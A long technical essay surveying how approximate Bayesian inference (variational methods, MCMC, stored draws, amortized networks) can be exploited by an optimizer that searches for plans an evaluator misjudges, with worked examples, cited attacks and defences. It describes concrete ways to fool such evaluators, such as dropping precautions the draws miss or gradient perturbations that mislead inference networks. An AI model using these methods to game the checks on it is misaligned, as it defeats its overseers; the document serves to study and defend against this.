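The left side doesn't depend on q, so raising the ELBO (the evidence lower bound) reduces the divergence by the same amount. Computing the ELBO takes only the prior, the likelihood and averages over q. But as Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) point out in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, its value doesn't show how good the fit is. Because log p(y) is unknown, an ELBO of −340 could belong to a perfect fit or a terrible one.

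The divergence averages log(q/p) over q. It is large if q puts probability where p has almost none, but a region where q has almost no probability adds almost nothing to the average, however probable that region is under p. A q that is too simple to match p therefore tends to shrink into a region where p is high.

### Two correlated variables

The most common family, called factorized or mean-field, treats the unknowns as independent. Suppose the exact posterior for X1 and X2 is normal, with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. Margossian and Saul (2023) show in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* that the best factorized normal approximation has the correct means but gives variable i a variance of 1/(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, where Σ is the exact covariance matrix. Here that is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, about a tenth of the correct value and equal to the variance of X1 when X2 is known.

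The error is larger for the sum X1 + X2. Its exact variance is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.95 = 3.9, but under the approximation it is 0.195. The exact probability that the sum exceeds 3 is 6.4%, but under the approximation it is about 5 in 10^12.

Suppose an insurer searches over contracts, using the approximation to score them. Each contract costs the insurer 100 if a weighted sum of X1 and X2 exceeds 2.12, where the squares of the weights add up to 1. (With equal weights, this means X1 + X2 exceeds 3.) The premium for each contract equals its exact expected loss, so every contract has an exact score of 0.

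| Weights on X1 and X2 | Exact chance of loss | Premium | Approximate chance of loss | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 and −0.71 | about 10^−21 | 0.0 | 5 × 10^−12 | 0.0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1.7% | 1.7 | 5 × 10^−12 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 and 0.32 | 4.5% | 4.5 | 5 × 10^−12 | 4.5 |
| 0.71 and 0.71 | 6.4% | 6.4 | 5 × 10^−12 | 6.4 |

The approximate posterior is equally wide in every direction, so the evaluator treats all the contracts as equally safe and ranks them by premium. A search that starts with X1 alone and adjusts the weights step by step towards a higher score ends at equal weights, where the approximation understates the risk most. The search can reach this point without any information about how the evaluator works, provided that larger risks tend to pay higher premiums.

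The understatement grows with the number of variables. For 64 variables with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, Margossian and Saul's formula shows that the factorized approximation roughly halves each variance but understates the variance of their sum by a factor of 64. The KL divergence is only about 1.6 nats, or 0.025 per variable. Margossian and Saul prove that, with a fixed positive correlation, the divergence per variable goes to zero as variables are added, even though each variance remains too small by a constant factor.

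Their proof that factorized approximations never overstate a variance covers only normal posteriors. On the non-normal examples they tried, the variances were too small on average, but not in every case. Yao and colleagues tested a standard model of coaching effects at eight schools and found that the approximation overstated the uncertainty about every school.

Minimizing KL(p‖q) instead would give each variable in the two-variable example its correct variance of 1. The sum would then have a variance of 2 and a 1.7% chance of exceeding 3, compared with the true 6.4%. This error is far smaller, but the search would still favor the sum because a factorized family cannot represent the correlation.

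### Missed modes

A mode is a peak of a distribution, and posteriors often have several, one for each rival explanation of the evidence. Yao and colleagues give the example of a posterior with 80% of its probability in a narrow peak around 0 and 20% in another around 3. If q is a single normal curve, the best fit covers the larger peak and misses the other. Its KL divergence from the posterior is only log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, while a curve wide enough to cover both peaks would have a much larger divergence because it would put probability in the empty gap between them. In general, missing an isolated mode of weight w adds −log(1 − w) to the divergence, so missing a mode with a weight of 0.001 adds only 0.001 nats.

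Suppose a plan yields 1 near the first peak and −10 near the second. Its exact score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2, but its approximate score is 1. The approximate score leaves out harm near the second peak, so a search that maximizes it will choose a plan with a small gain near the first peak, however much harm the plan does near the second.

Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025) prove in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* that better optimization cannot prevent mode collapse when the variational family is factorized. In a simple case, the exact posterior has two variables and two components, one in which both variables are negative and one in which both are positive. If the approximation q treats the variables as independent and makes each equally likely to be negative or positive, it must put a quarter of its probability in each of the two corners where the signs differ.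 The exact posterior gives those corners no probability, so the divergence is infinite. To keep it finite, q must put all its probability in one component.

The theorem allows for the slight overlap between real components. Suppose two factorized components have equal weight, and each has all but a millionth of its probability in its own corner. Then, by the theorem, q puts at most about 0.3% of its probability in the neglected corner, although the exact posterior puts 50% there.

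The choice of component can also be unstable. If the two components are factorized and don't overlap, q puts all its probability on the one with the larger weight. An optimizer that controls some of the evidence can exploit this by moving the exact weight of an explanation from 49% to 51%. That hardly changes any plan's exact score, but the approximate weight jumps from 0 to 1. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) develops gradient-based searches for inputs that shift a Bayesian model's point predictions or its whole predictive distribution. Such a search can succeed without exploiting the approximation, since the exact posterior may have moved just as far.

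Sheng and colleagues propose rotating the coordinates before factorizing. In their example, one rotated variable separates the two components and the other is independent of it, so a factorized distribution can fit both components. They leave mixtures of more than two components to future work. *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) studies another remedy for Gaussian mixtures, which is to fit a flattened version of the posterior first and sharpen it gradually. This can help when the algorithm gets stuck although its family could represent every mode, but not when the best member of a factorized family has only one mode. *An Analysis of Posterior Collapse, Parameterization and Initialization* (2026) still describes missing modes and understated variance as problems of variational inference.

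### What diagnostics and error bounds miss

To try to catch a bad fit before relying on it, Yao and colleagues draw values of θ from q and compute the importance ratio p(θ, y)/q(θ) for each. If q is too narrow, a few draws in its tails have very large ratios. They measure how heavy the tail of the ratios' distribution is with a number k̂, from *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015). They regard a fit with k̂ below 0.5 as close, one between 0.5 and 0.7 as imperfect but usable, and one above 0.7 as unreliable. They also recommend using the ratios to reweight the draws, which usually reduces the error.

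The diagnostic detects some serious failures. For a cancer data set with 7,129 variables and 72 patients, variational inference took minutes and MCMC took hours, but k̂ for the variational fit was 9.8. The diagnostic would also detect the failure of the insurer's approximation. For two normal variables with a positive correlation, the theoretical value of k for the factorized fit equals the correlation, here 0.95.

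With a correlation of 0.65, however, the approximation would pass the usual threshold. It would put the probability that the sum exceeds 3 at 0.26%, when the exact figure is 4.9%. An insurer that skipped the reweighting would understate the risk by a factor of nearly 20.

The diagnostic also cannot detect isolated modes that q misses, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. In their example with peaks at 0 and 3, every draw comes from the peak that q covers, where the ratio of the exact posterior to q is a constant 0.8. The ratios have no heavy tail, so k is 0, which indicates a perfect fit even though q omits a fifth of the probability. Yao and colleagues suggest restarting the algorithm from widely scattered points to look for other modes.

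The second diagnostic draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them, runs variational inference on the data, and checks whether the estimates are systematically too high or too low. This can reveal a missed mode, but it measures average performance over data sets drawn from the model. In the cancer example, one coefficient passed the check although the approximation badly underestimated it on the actual data. An optimizer that chooses the evidence can pick data sets that are rare in the simulations and contribute little to the average.

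*Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues, 2019) shows that a small KL divergence guarantees little about an approximation. In one of its examples, the approximation q is a standard normal distribution and the exact posterior p is a t-distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. With two degrees of freedom, p has infinite variance, yet KL(q‖p) is below 0.12. The probability that θ exceeds 10 is about 0.5% under p and less than 1 in 10^23 under q.

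They therefore bound the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the distance is at most ε, the estimated posterior mean is off by at most ε. So is each standard deviation, if the distance averages squared movements. They compute the bound from a lower and an upper estimate of log p(y) and from the spread of the approximation. The table gives their results for the eight schools and for a regression with two correlated coefficients. In its widest direction, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 9.7 for the schools and 0.93 for the regression. The covariance error is on the same scale.

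| Approximation | k̂ | Wasserstein bound | Error in means | Error in standard deviations | Covariance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools, original variables | 0.88 | 983 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 8.4 |
| Schools, rewritten variables | 0.55 | 15 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Schools, rewritten, heavier tails | 0.40 | 29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| Regression, factorized, minimizing KL(q‖p) | 0.92 | 4.4 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
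| Regression, factorized, wider-fitting divergence | 0.34 | 8.4 | under 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Regression, correlations allowed | −0.93 | 0.39 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.1 |

The fifth row is the worrying one for an evaluator because the covariance error is large even though the means and standard deviations are nearly right and k̂ is reassuring. The approximation omits the correlation between the two coefficients, and a search over combinations of them would exploit that omission. Huggins and colleagues conclude that k̂ shows whether reweighting will work, not whether the fit is accurate. *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024), which estimates distances to supernovae, also found k̂ ineffective for judging its fits.

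The Wasserstein bound does flag the fifth row, but it is very loose. It is 15 for the rewritten schools model, where the means are off by 0.14. The bound also limits the error in a plan's score only if the payoff changes gradually with θ. If the payoff changes by at most 10 per unit, a distance of 0.39 allows an error of up to 3.9. The distance alone gives no limit for the insurer's contracts, whose payoff jumps from 0 to −100 at a threshold, or for an optimizer that can design arbitrarily steep payoffs.

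Missed modes also make the bound unreliable, because its upper estimate of log p(y) comes from draws from the approximation. If those draws never reach the second peak, the upper estimate is wrong and nearly equals the lower one, so the computed error is close to zero even though the formula for the bound is correct.

### When the approximation chooses its own evidence

More data would correct some of these errors if the data didn't depend on the evaluator's decisions, but often they do. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses between actions with unknown average rewards. The agent draws one value for each action's average reward from its posterior, takes the action with the highest value, and updates on the reward it receives.

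In one simulation, the two actions had average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and the prior wrongly favoured the second. An agent that drew from the exact posterior usually discovered the mistake within 100 rounds. Another agent drew from an approximation with the correct mean but only 0.3 times the correct standard deviation. It mostly kept choosing the worse action, so it collected little evidence about the better one, and even the exact posterior given that evidence did not clearly favour either action.

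Phan and colleagues prove that an approximation can stay within a constant KL(q‖p) of the exact posterior in every round and still lead the agent to choose the worse action forever. A modest amount of random exploration fixes this, as long as the agent keeps trying every action, however rarely. If the constant limit is on KL(p‖q) instead, the approximation can be too wide, and the agent may keep choosing the worse action at a fixed rate even after the exact posterior has settled, which more exploration doesn't fix.

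### Samplers that miss a mode

MCMC, a random walk whose long-run distribution is the posterior, is not restricted to a simple family of distributions. At each step, the basic algorithm proposes a value near the current one. It moves there if the new value is more probable, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the new value's posterior probability divided by the current value's. The unknown p(y) cancels out of this ratio.

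Martin, Frazier and Robert (2021) explain in *Approximating Bayes in the 21st Century* that statisticians call these sampling methods exact because, under suitable conditions, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M as the number of draws, M, grows. Dependence between successive draws changes the constant that multiplies 1/√M but not the rate. They add that this constant can leave a considerable error even when M is very large.

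Two separate peaks can make the constant enormous. Suppose the posterior has two equal normal peaks with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −5 and 5. Only about 3.4 millionths of the probability lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A walk with steps no longer than 1 must land in that gap to cross between the peaks, so its chance of crossing in 10,000 steps is at most about 3.4%. Nearly every run will describe one peak accurately and contain no sign of the other.

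*Improving the evaluation of samplers on multi-modal targets* (2025) explains that walks started at the known modes may sample each one well and still get their relative weights wrong. If five walks start in each of two modes and none crosses, the samples split evenly between the modes, even when the exact weights are 95% and 5%. A plan that does harm only in the larger mode would then have a true risk of 95% and an estimated risk of 50%.

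*On the query complexity of sampling from non-log-concave distributions* (He and Zhang, 2025) shows that no sampler that queries the unnormalized log density and its slope at points it chooses can avoid this in general. Let d be the number of dimensions, L a limit on how quickly the slope changes, M a limit on the average squared distance from the origin, and ε the permitted error in total variation distance. Any such sampler needs at least (LM/(dε))^Ω(d) queries on some distributions, where Ω(d) means an exponent that grows at least in proportion to d.

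The proof places a small bump with probability about ε in one of a huge number of non-overlapping balls. Queries away from the bump return the same answers wherever it is, so the algorithm has to check nearly every ball. An optimizer that supplied the evidence responsible for the bump may already have its location, in which case it can offer a plan that does harm only there.

He and Zhang also give an algorithm whose query count has the same form as their lower bound, so the bound is close to the best possible. *Sampling from multi-modal distributions with polynomial query complexity in fixed dimension* (2025) gives a sampler whose query count is polynomial in everything except the dimension. An evaluator may therefore be able to sample reliably from a posterior with many peaks when there are three unknowns, but has no such guarantee when there are three hundred.

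### A hundred unlikely hypotheses

Even exact, independent draws from the posterior can miss hypotheses. If a hypothesis has a probability of 0.001, the chance that it never appears in 1,000 draws is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. If there are 100 such hypotheses, the draws will miss about 37 of them. A plan that is harmful under only those 37 has a true risk of about 3.7% and an estimated risk of zero.

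A simple search can find this plan from the scores alone. Suppose each hypothesis describes a different accident, which a matching precaution prevents. Dropping a precaution adds 0.05 to the score but subtracts 100 if the accident happens. Each accident has probability 0.001, so the exact expected effect is 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05. The evaluator estimates this effect from 1,000 draws. If none of them contains the accident, the estimate is +0.05. If exactly one does, the estimate is 0.05 − 100/1,000 = −0.05, and each additional draw containing the accident lowers it further.

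The search tries dropping one precaution at a time and keeps each change that raises the reported score. After 100 trials, it has dropped about 37 precautions, all against accidents that don't appear in the draws. The reported score has risen by 1.85, while the exact score has fallen by the same amount.

If someone had written down the plan before the evaluator made its draws, this outcome would have been almost impossible. The probability that a 3.7% risk doesn't show up in any of 1,000 draws is about 4 in 10^17. The usual standard error, 0.6 percentage points, would then have been a valid measure of the uncertainty. It doesn't apply here because the search used the draws to choose the plan.

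### Fixed draws and fresh draws

Suppose the evaluator makes 1,000 new draws before scoring the finished plan. About 37 of them will contain an accident that the plan no longer prevents, and the score will be about −1.85, give or take 0.6. If the search also used fresh draws for each evaluation, it could still wrongly drop precautions, since every new set would miss about 37 accidents. But the missed accidents would differ from one evaluation to the next, so the plan's score could not benefit from all of them.

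Fresh draws don't remove the optimizer's curse. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the likely error in an average of independent draws. If the evaluator makes 1,000 fresh draws for each of a million plans, then with 95% confidence every estimated risk is within about 9.4 percentage points of the true one. To reduce that margin to one point, the evaluator needs about 88,000 draws for each plan.

A fixed set of draws can also be safe if it is large enough for every plan the optimizer could reach. There are 2^100 ways to choose which precautions to drop. By the same inequality, about 365,000 fixed draws are enough to estimate the risk of all of them to within one percentage point, again with 95% confidence, which is far fewer than drawing afresh for every plan would take. The trouble in the example came from reusing a sample too small for the number of available plans. The required number of draws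 grows with the logarithm of the number of plans, so if specifying a plan takes a million bits, the evaluator needs about 3.5 billion draws.

Rerunning a method with new random numbers helps only against random errors. A new MCMC run from the same starting point will probably stay in the same peak, and a new variational fit from a factorized family will again omit the correlation. New runs also take computing time, so users often store one set of posterior draws and score everything with it.

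### Adaptive queries to a fixed sketch

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem for linear sketches. A linear sketch compresses a long list of n numbers, x, into a shorter list Ax, where A is a random matrix with r rows. The algorithm draws A once, keeps it secret, and answers questions about x from Ax alone. For any x chosen without knowledge of A, a sketch with few rows can estimate the Euclidean norm of x (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) with high probability.

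Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, proved that this fails when later inputs depend on earlier answers, even if the sketch only has to tell whether the norm is at most 1 or at least B. For every sketch with r rows, where r is up to n − O(log(nB)), an attacker who sees only the answers can, with high probability, find a distribution of inputs on which the sketch is wrong a constant fraction of the time. The attack takes at most r rounds and a number of queries polynomial in r and B, and it works even if the sketch has unlimited computing power.

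1. Send many random vectors and note which ones the sketch reports as large. On average, these lie slightly closer than the others to the directions that A measures.
2. Find the direction that the reported vectors have most in common. It lies almost entirely within the space that A measures.
3. Repeat the process with vectors at right angles to every direction found so far, until only a few measured directions remain unknown.
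4. Send vectors at right angles to the known directions. The sketch now has too little information to distinguish short vectors from long ones.

Later work measures more closely how many queries such attacks need. In *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs*, Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) break the standard estimator for CountSketch, a widely used sketch, with roughly as many queries as the sketch's size. They also propose another estimator that withstands a number of queries quadratic in that size. *The Cost of Compression* (2025) gives attacks on norm estimation that need a quadratic number of queries, a bound it describes as tight.

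Stored posterior draws are also a kind of linear sketch. A plan is a long list of payoffs, one for each hypothesis, and the evaluator uses only the payoffs at the hypotheses it drew. Hardt and Woodruff's theorem applies directly if the evaluator estimates a plan's average squared payoff (a measure of how widely the results may vary), the optimizer can set every payoff freely, and there are many more hypotheses than draws. Real plans rarely allow that much freedom, because an action usually has related effects under related hypotheses.

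The theorem doesn't apply to estimates of how often a plan does harm. Such an estimate answers a counting query, a request for the fraction of cases with a given property. Hardt and Woodruff contrast their result with earlier work on differential privacy, which adds carefully chosen noise to answers to conceal individual records. That work shows how to answer a nearly exponential number of adaptive counting queries.

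Adding noise to the scores helps because the search then needs many more queries. For each precaution, the search has to distinguish a change of +0.05 from one of −0.05. If the evaluator adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each score, this takes roughly 400 repetitions per precaution, or 40,000 queries instead of 100. The evaluator can still detect a loss of 1.85 despite the noise if it scores the finished plan on new draws.

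### How large a sample must be when an adversary supplies the data

In *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019) consider an adversary that chooses the data, whereas Hardt and Woodruff's attacker chooses the questions. The adversary sends items one at a time to an algorithm that keeps a random sample, and can see the current sample after each item.

One attack on a sampling algorithm uses numbers between 0 and 1. The adversary first sends 0.5. If the algorithm keeps it, all later numbers will be larger; otherwise, they will all be smaller. The adversary repeats this with the midpoint of the remaining range, so the sample ends up containing exactly the smallest numbers in the stream. If the algorithm keeps each of 1,000 numbers with 10% probability, the median of the sample lies at about the 5th percentile of the data.

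The attack halves the range every time, so 1,000 items require numbers with about 1,000 binary digits. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that limited precision protects the sample. Let R be the collection of sets whose frequencies the sample should reproduce, |R| the number of sets in it, ε the permitted error in each frequency, and δ the permitted chance of failure. For reservoir sampling, which keeps a uniform sample of fixed size k, it is enough that

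k ≥ 2 (ln |R| + ln(2/δ)) / ε².

When the data are fixed in advance, the VC dimension of R replaces ln |R|, with a different constant in front. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of points from which the sets in R can pick out every subgroup, and it can be much smaller than ln |R|. For the question "what fraction of the numbers is below b?", the VC dimension is 1 however many values b can take. With 32-bit numbers, ln |R| is about 22, and an error of 5 percentage points with 99% confidence requires about 22,000 items. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev show that the larger sample is largely unavoidable by constructing a collection with a VC dimension of 1 for which reservoir sampling fails if k is below a constant times ln |R| / ln n, where n is the length of the stream.

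This requirement doesn't apply to ordinary posterior sampling, where the evaluator draws independently from a posterior that stays fixed while the optimizer searches for a plan. The VC dimension then determines a sufficient sample size, even if the optimizer sees every draw, because the guarantee covers all the plans in the collection at once. The adaptive bound applies when the optimizer supplies evidence over time and the evaluator saves work by updating on a random sample of it. If the optimizer can see which items the evaluator keeps, it can make that sample unrepresentative, and even exact inference from the sample will give a misleading posterior.

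## How easily are amortized inference networks misled?

Variational inference and sampling both start over with each new observation. Amortized inference does most of its computation in advance, by training a network that can then return an approximate posterior in a fraction of a second. This speed also helps an optimizer, which can try millions of inputs with little computation. An optimizer with a copy of the network can do even better by calculating which small change to an input would alter the output most.

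### Neural posterior estimation

The usual method, neural posterior estimation, needs a prior over the unknown quantities θ and a simulator, which is a program that generates artificial observations x for any given θ.

1. Draw θ from the prior and run the simulator to get x. Repeat this, say, 100,000 times.
2. Train a network q(θ | x), which takes x as input and outputs a probability distribution over θ. Training raises the probability that the network gives to the θ that actually produced each x. The loss, which training minimizes, is the average of −log q(θ | x) over all the pairs.
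3. Give the trained network a real observation. A single pass through the network yields the approximate posterior.

The output is often a normalizing flow, which transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one whose density is still easy to compute. The method never evaluates a likelihood, so scientists can use it with simulators whose likelihood has no usable formula.

O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025) explain in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* that, apart from a constant, the expected loss is

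E_x[KL(p(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x))],

where the average runs over the observations that the simulator generates. A flexible enough network that reached the minimum would match the exact posterior on all of them. In practice, training stops at a small average divergence, which still permits a large error on rare inputs. Suppose the network is off by 50 nats on a set of observations that the simulator generates one time in a million. This adds only 0.00005 nats to the loss, and there is a 90% chance that 100,000 simulations include no example from the set. The loss puts no limit at all on the error for observations that the simulator never generates.

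### The amortization gap

The encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) is also an amortized inference network. The VAE's decoder generates an image from a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and the encoder maps an image to an approximate posterior over the codes that could have produced it.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separated two sources of error in the encoder. Let L[q] be the ELBO of the encoder's output for an image, and L[q*] the ELBO of the best distribution in the same family for that image. Then

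log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q]).

The first bracket is the approximation gap, which arises because the family is too simple, and the second is the amortization gap, which arises because the network outputs the wrong member of that family. Cremer and colleagues found q* by optimizing separately for each image. The table gives their results in nats for three collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and simplified photographs from CIFAR-10.

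| Images | Family | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | factorized | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Digits | flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Clothing | factorized | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Clothing | flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Photographs | factorized | 14.75 | 37.47 |
| Photographs | flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 |

On the photographs, the flexible family removed most of the approximation gap but left an amortization gap of 42 nats. These errors are on training images, so unfamiliar inputs don't explain them. With the factorized family, a larger encoder reduced the amortization gap for clothing from 4.22 to 3.09. But *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an over-flexible encoder generalizes worse and that limiting its capacity can prevent overfitting.

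### A search for misleading observations

Cremer and colleagues measured the gap on ordinary images. Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, instead searched for adversarial perturbations, small changes to an observation that cause a large error. For an observation x, their search looks for the change δ that solves

maximize KL(q(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

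The attack takes 200 steps, each in the direction that raises the divergence fastest, and shortens the perturbation δ whenever its length exceeds ε. Finding that direction requires the network's gradients, so the attacker must have a copy of the network.

They tested six tasks:

| Task | Unknowns | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Gaussian model | 10 | 10 noisy numbers |
| Predators and prey (Lotka-Volterra) | 4 | both populations at 50 times |
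| Handwritten digits from a VAE's decoder | 3 | 28 × 28 image |
| Neuron (Hodgkin-Huxley) | 7 | voltage at 200 times |
| Epidemic (SIR) | 2 | infections at 50 times |
| Epidemic on a map (spatial SIR) | 2 | 30 × 30 grid |

For each task, they trained a network on 100,000 simulations and attacked it on 10,000 observations it had not seen in training. For comparison, they also added random noise of the same length as the attack's perturbation to each observation. On every task except the linear Gaussian one, the attack changed the network's posterior by several orders of magnitude more than the noise did. The networks also became confident about wrong values. A region to which a posterior assigns 90% probability should contain the true θ about 90% of the time, but under strong attacks such regions contained it far less often.

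The perturbations were small even compared with the simulators' own noise. For the digits, the largest had a length of 0.5. The simulator adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each of the 784 pixels, which gives a typical length of 0.05 × √784, or 1.4. But this noise is spread over 784 directions and moves the image by only about 0.05 in any one of them. An attack of length 0.5 in a single direction moves the image by ten standard deviations in that direction. The network will almost certainly never have seen such an image in training, although the change is only about a third as long as typical noise.

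For small changes, the effect of a perturbation on the network's output is approximately

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the output is to each direction of change in the input. The best attack follows F's most sensitive direction, while random noise has the average effect over all directions. If x consists of d numbers, the best attack can therefore have at most d times the effect of random noise. In the linear Gaussian task most directions are about equally sensitive, which explains why noise did nearly as much as the attack there. For the epidemic task d is 50, so a difference of several orders of magnitude would mean that the network's output changed much faster than this formula predicts.

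Gloeckler and colleagues also attacked a network trained on a realistic scientific model of a neural circuit in the crab *Cancer borealis* that drives rhythmic movements of the stomach. The model has 31 unknown parameters, eight membrane conductances for each of its three neurons and one parameter for each of its seven synapses. An observation is three voltage traces of 800 points each. They ran 8 million simulations and trained the network on the 750,000 that were biologically plausible. An attack again produced a very different posterior, and simulations with parameters drawn from it no longer resembled the recording.

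### Did the network fail, or did the exact posterior move?

A large change in the network's output may reflect a change in the exact posterior, which also depends on the data, rather than an inference gap. In the linear Gaussian task, where the exact posterior has a formula, a perturbation of length 1.05 can move it by up to about 55 nats. Gloeckler and colleagues found that attacks on most networks trained with 100,000 simulations came close to this limit, so their effect mainly reflected how sensitive exact inference is. Networks trained with only 1,000 simulations could be far more sensitive than the exact posterior.

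On the other tasks, they first drew parameters from the attacked posterior and ran the simulator on them. Parameters from the exact posterior should reproduce the perturbed observation fairly well, but the attacked network's parameters reproduced neither the perturbed observation nor the original. In one case, the original and perturbed voltage traces each had a single spike, but the simulated traces had two.

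They also compared attacks on five types of output distribution, from a simple normal to two kinds of flow. The most vulnerable observations differed considerably between networks, but they should have been the same for every network if the attacks worked by moving the exact posterior. Some came from parameter values with plenty of training data, so scarce data can't fully explain the vulnerability.

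The most direct evidence comes from comparing the network with MCMC on the tasks with a computable likelihood. For the digits and for predators and prey, the perturbations misled the network but barely changed the MCMC posterior. For the epidemic, the MCMC posterior also moved substantially. One perturbed epidemic curve, for example, rose again after infections had almost disappeared, which the simulator cannot produce. Exact inference would also struggle with such data, because the model is wrong for it. But the network's posterior was still far from the MCMC one, and its predictions often seemed arbitrary.

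The attacks show that the inference gap can be large on inputs close to ordinary ones. They don't directly measure exploitation of a plan's score, because the search maximized any change in the posterior, regardless of which plans that favoured. In a further test, the search instead reduced the probability of the true parameters, which also badly damaged the networks' coverage. To make a particular plan score well, an optimizer would need to move the posterior towards parameters under which that plan scores well, which is harder.

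### Smoother networks and their price

Gloeckler and colleagues' defence penalizes sensitivity during training. The natural penalty is the largest eigenvalue of F, which gives the effect of the strongest small attack. That eigenvalue is slow to compute, so they penalize the trace of F instead. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so it is never smaller than the largest one, and it can be estimated from a few random draws per observation. In one comparison, training took under two minutes with their penalty and five hours with the exact eigenvalue.

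All their defences greatly reduced the effect of attacks, including two that train on adversarial examples. The costs in training time differed, as these averages for 100,000 simulations show:

| Training method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| No defence | 60 |
| Penalty on the trace of F | 250 |
| Training on adversarial examples | 770 |
| Penalty on the divergence that an attack causes (TRADES) | 2,790 |

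The penalty also makes posteriors wider. If it is strong enough, the network ignores the data and returns the prior, which no perturbation can change. Gloeckler and colleagues found that moderate penalties made networks much more robust and only slightly less accurate on clean data. In the crab model, the defended network gave similar posteriors with and without the attack, and simulations from both matched the recordings. Its posteriors were too wide, which in science is often better than confident error but is still a problem for an evaluator. In the fire network, for example, returning the prior would put the chance of fire after an alarm at 1%, when the exact figure is 37%.

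Averaging ten separately trained networks barely helped, even though attacks differ a lot between networks. The search targeted the average, so it could look for a change that misled all ten, and it probably found one. If the ten agree on the original observation and even one network's posterior stays the same, the average still gives every region at least a tenth of its original probability, so the divergence can't exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats. The ensemble was about as vulnerable as a single network, and strong attacks on a single network produced divergences far above that limit on several tasks. Adding random noise to the training data also did little.

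### Repairing an autoencoder's posterior with MCMC

If an attack hardly moves the exact posterior, some extra computation on each input might correct the encoder's error. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022) tested this in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*. Their attacker changes an image slightly so that the encoder assigns it a very different latent code, and the decoder then reconstructs a different image. The defender starts from the encoder's code and runs Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a form of MCMC that uses the slope of the log density to make longer moves. HMC needs only the decoder's likelihood and the prior over codes, so it can move away from a code that fits the image badly.

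Kuzina and colleagues bound the total variation distance between the repaired posterior for the attacked image and the encoder's posterior for the original image. It is at most the sum of three terms:

- the distance between the walk and the exact posterior for the attacked image, which shrinks as the walk continues;
- √(KL/2) between the exact posteriors for the original and attacked images;
- √(KL/2) between the encoder's posterior and the exact posterior for the original image, which is the ordinary inference gap.

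They prove that the middle term vanishes as the attack shrinks toward zero, but the proof does not bound the term for an attack of a given size.

The table gives their results on images of digits and clothing. Similarity compares the reconstructions of the original and attacked images, and is 1 when they are identical. Accuracy is based on a classifier that takes the latent code as input. Without an attack, it is the share of images classified correctly, and under attack, it is the share whose classification stays the same. The attack could change each pixel by at most 0.1.

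| Images | Defence | Similarity under attack | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | none | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Digits | HMC | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Clothing | none | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Clothing | HMC | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.14 |

HMC helped the reconstructions much more than the classifier. Kuzina and colleagues say it does not reduce performance on clean inputs. This is true of reconstruction error, but classification accuracy fell on both sets of images. On a third set, of coloured digits, it fell from 1.00 to 0.42. They trained the classifier on the encoder's codes, so it may have handled the codes repaired by HMC badly. An evaluator that feeds a posterior into a separate scoring rule could have the same problem.

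The repair also loses much of the speed of amortized inference, since Kuzina and colleagues considered walks of up to 1,000 steps. A walk that starts near the wrong peak may also stay there, as often happens with MCMC.

### Checking the posterior with importance weights

A cheaper use of the likelihood is to check the network's draws. Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) did this for gravitational waves in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*. Their network estimates the properties of two merging black holes from detector data. They weight each draw θᵢ by the importance ratio that the k̂ diagnostic also uses,

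wᵢ = p(x | θᵢ) p(θᵢ) / q(θᵢ | x).

Reweighting the draws corrects the posterior, and the sample efficiency, (Σwᵢ)² / (n Σwᵢ²), measures what fraction of the n draws remains useful. If 999 draws have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 1,000, the efficiency is about 0.4%, so the 1,000 draws are worth about four equally weighted ones.

Across 42 observed mergers, the median efficiency was 10.9% with one physical model of the signal and 4.4% with a slower one. At 4.4%, 100,000 draws leave 4,400 useful ones. The network alone typically took less than a minute. With the slower model, reweighting took about ten hours per event on 64 processor cores, compared with several months for standard samplers.

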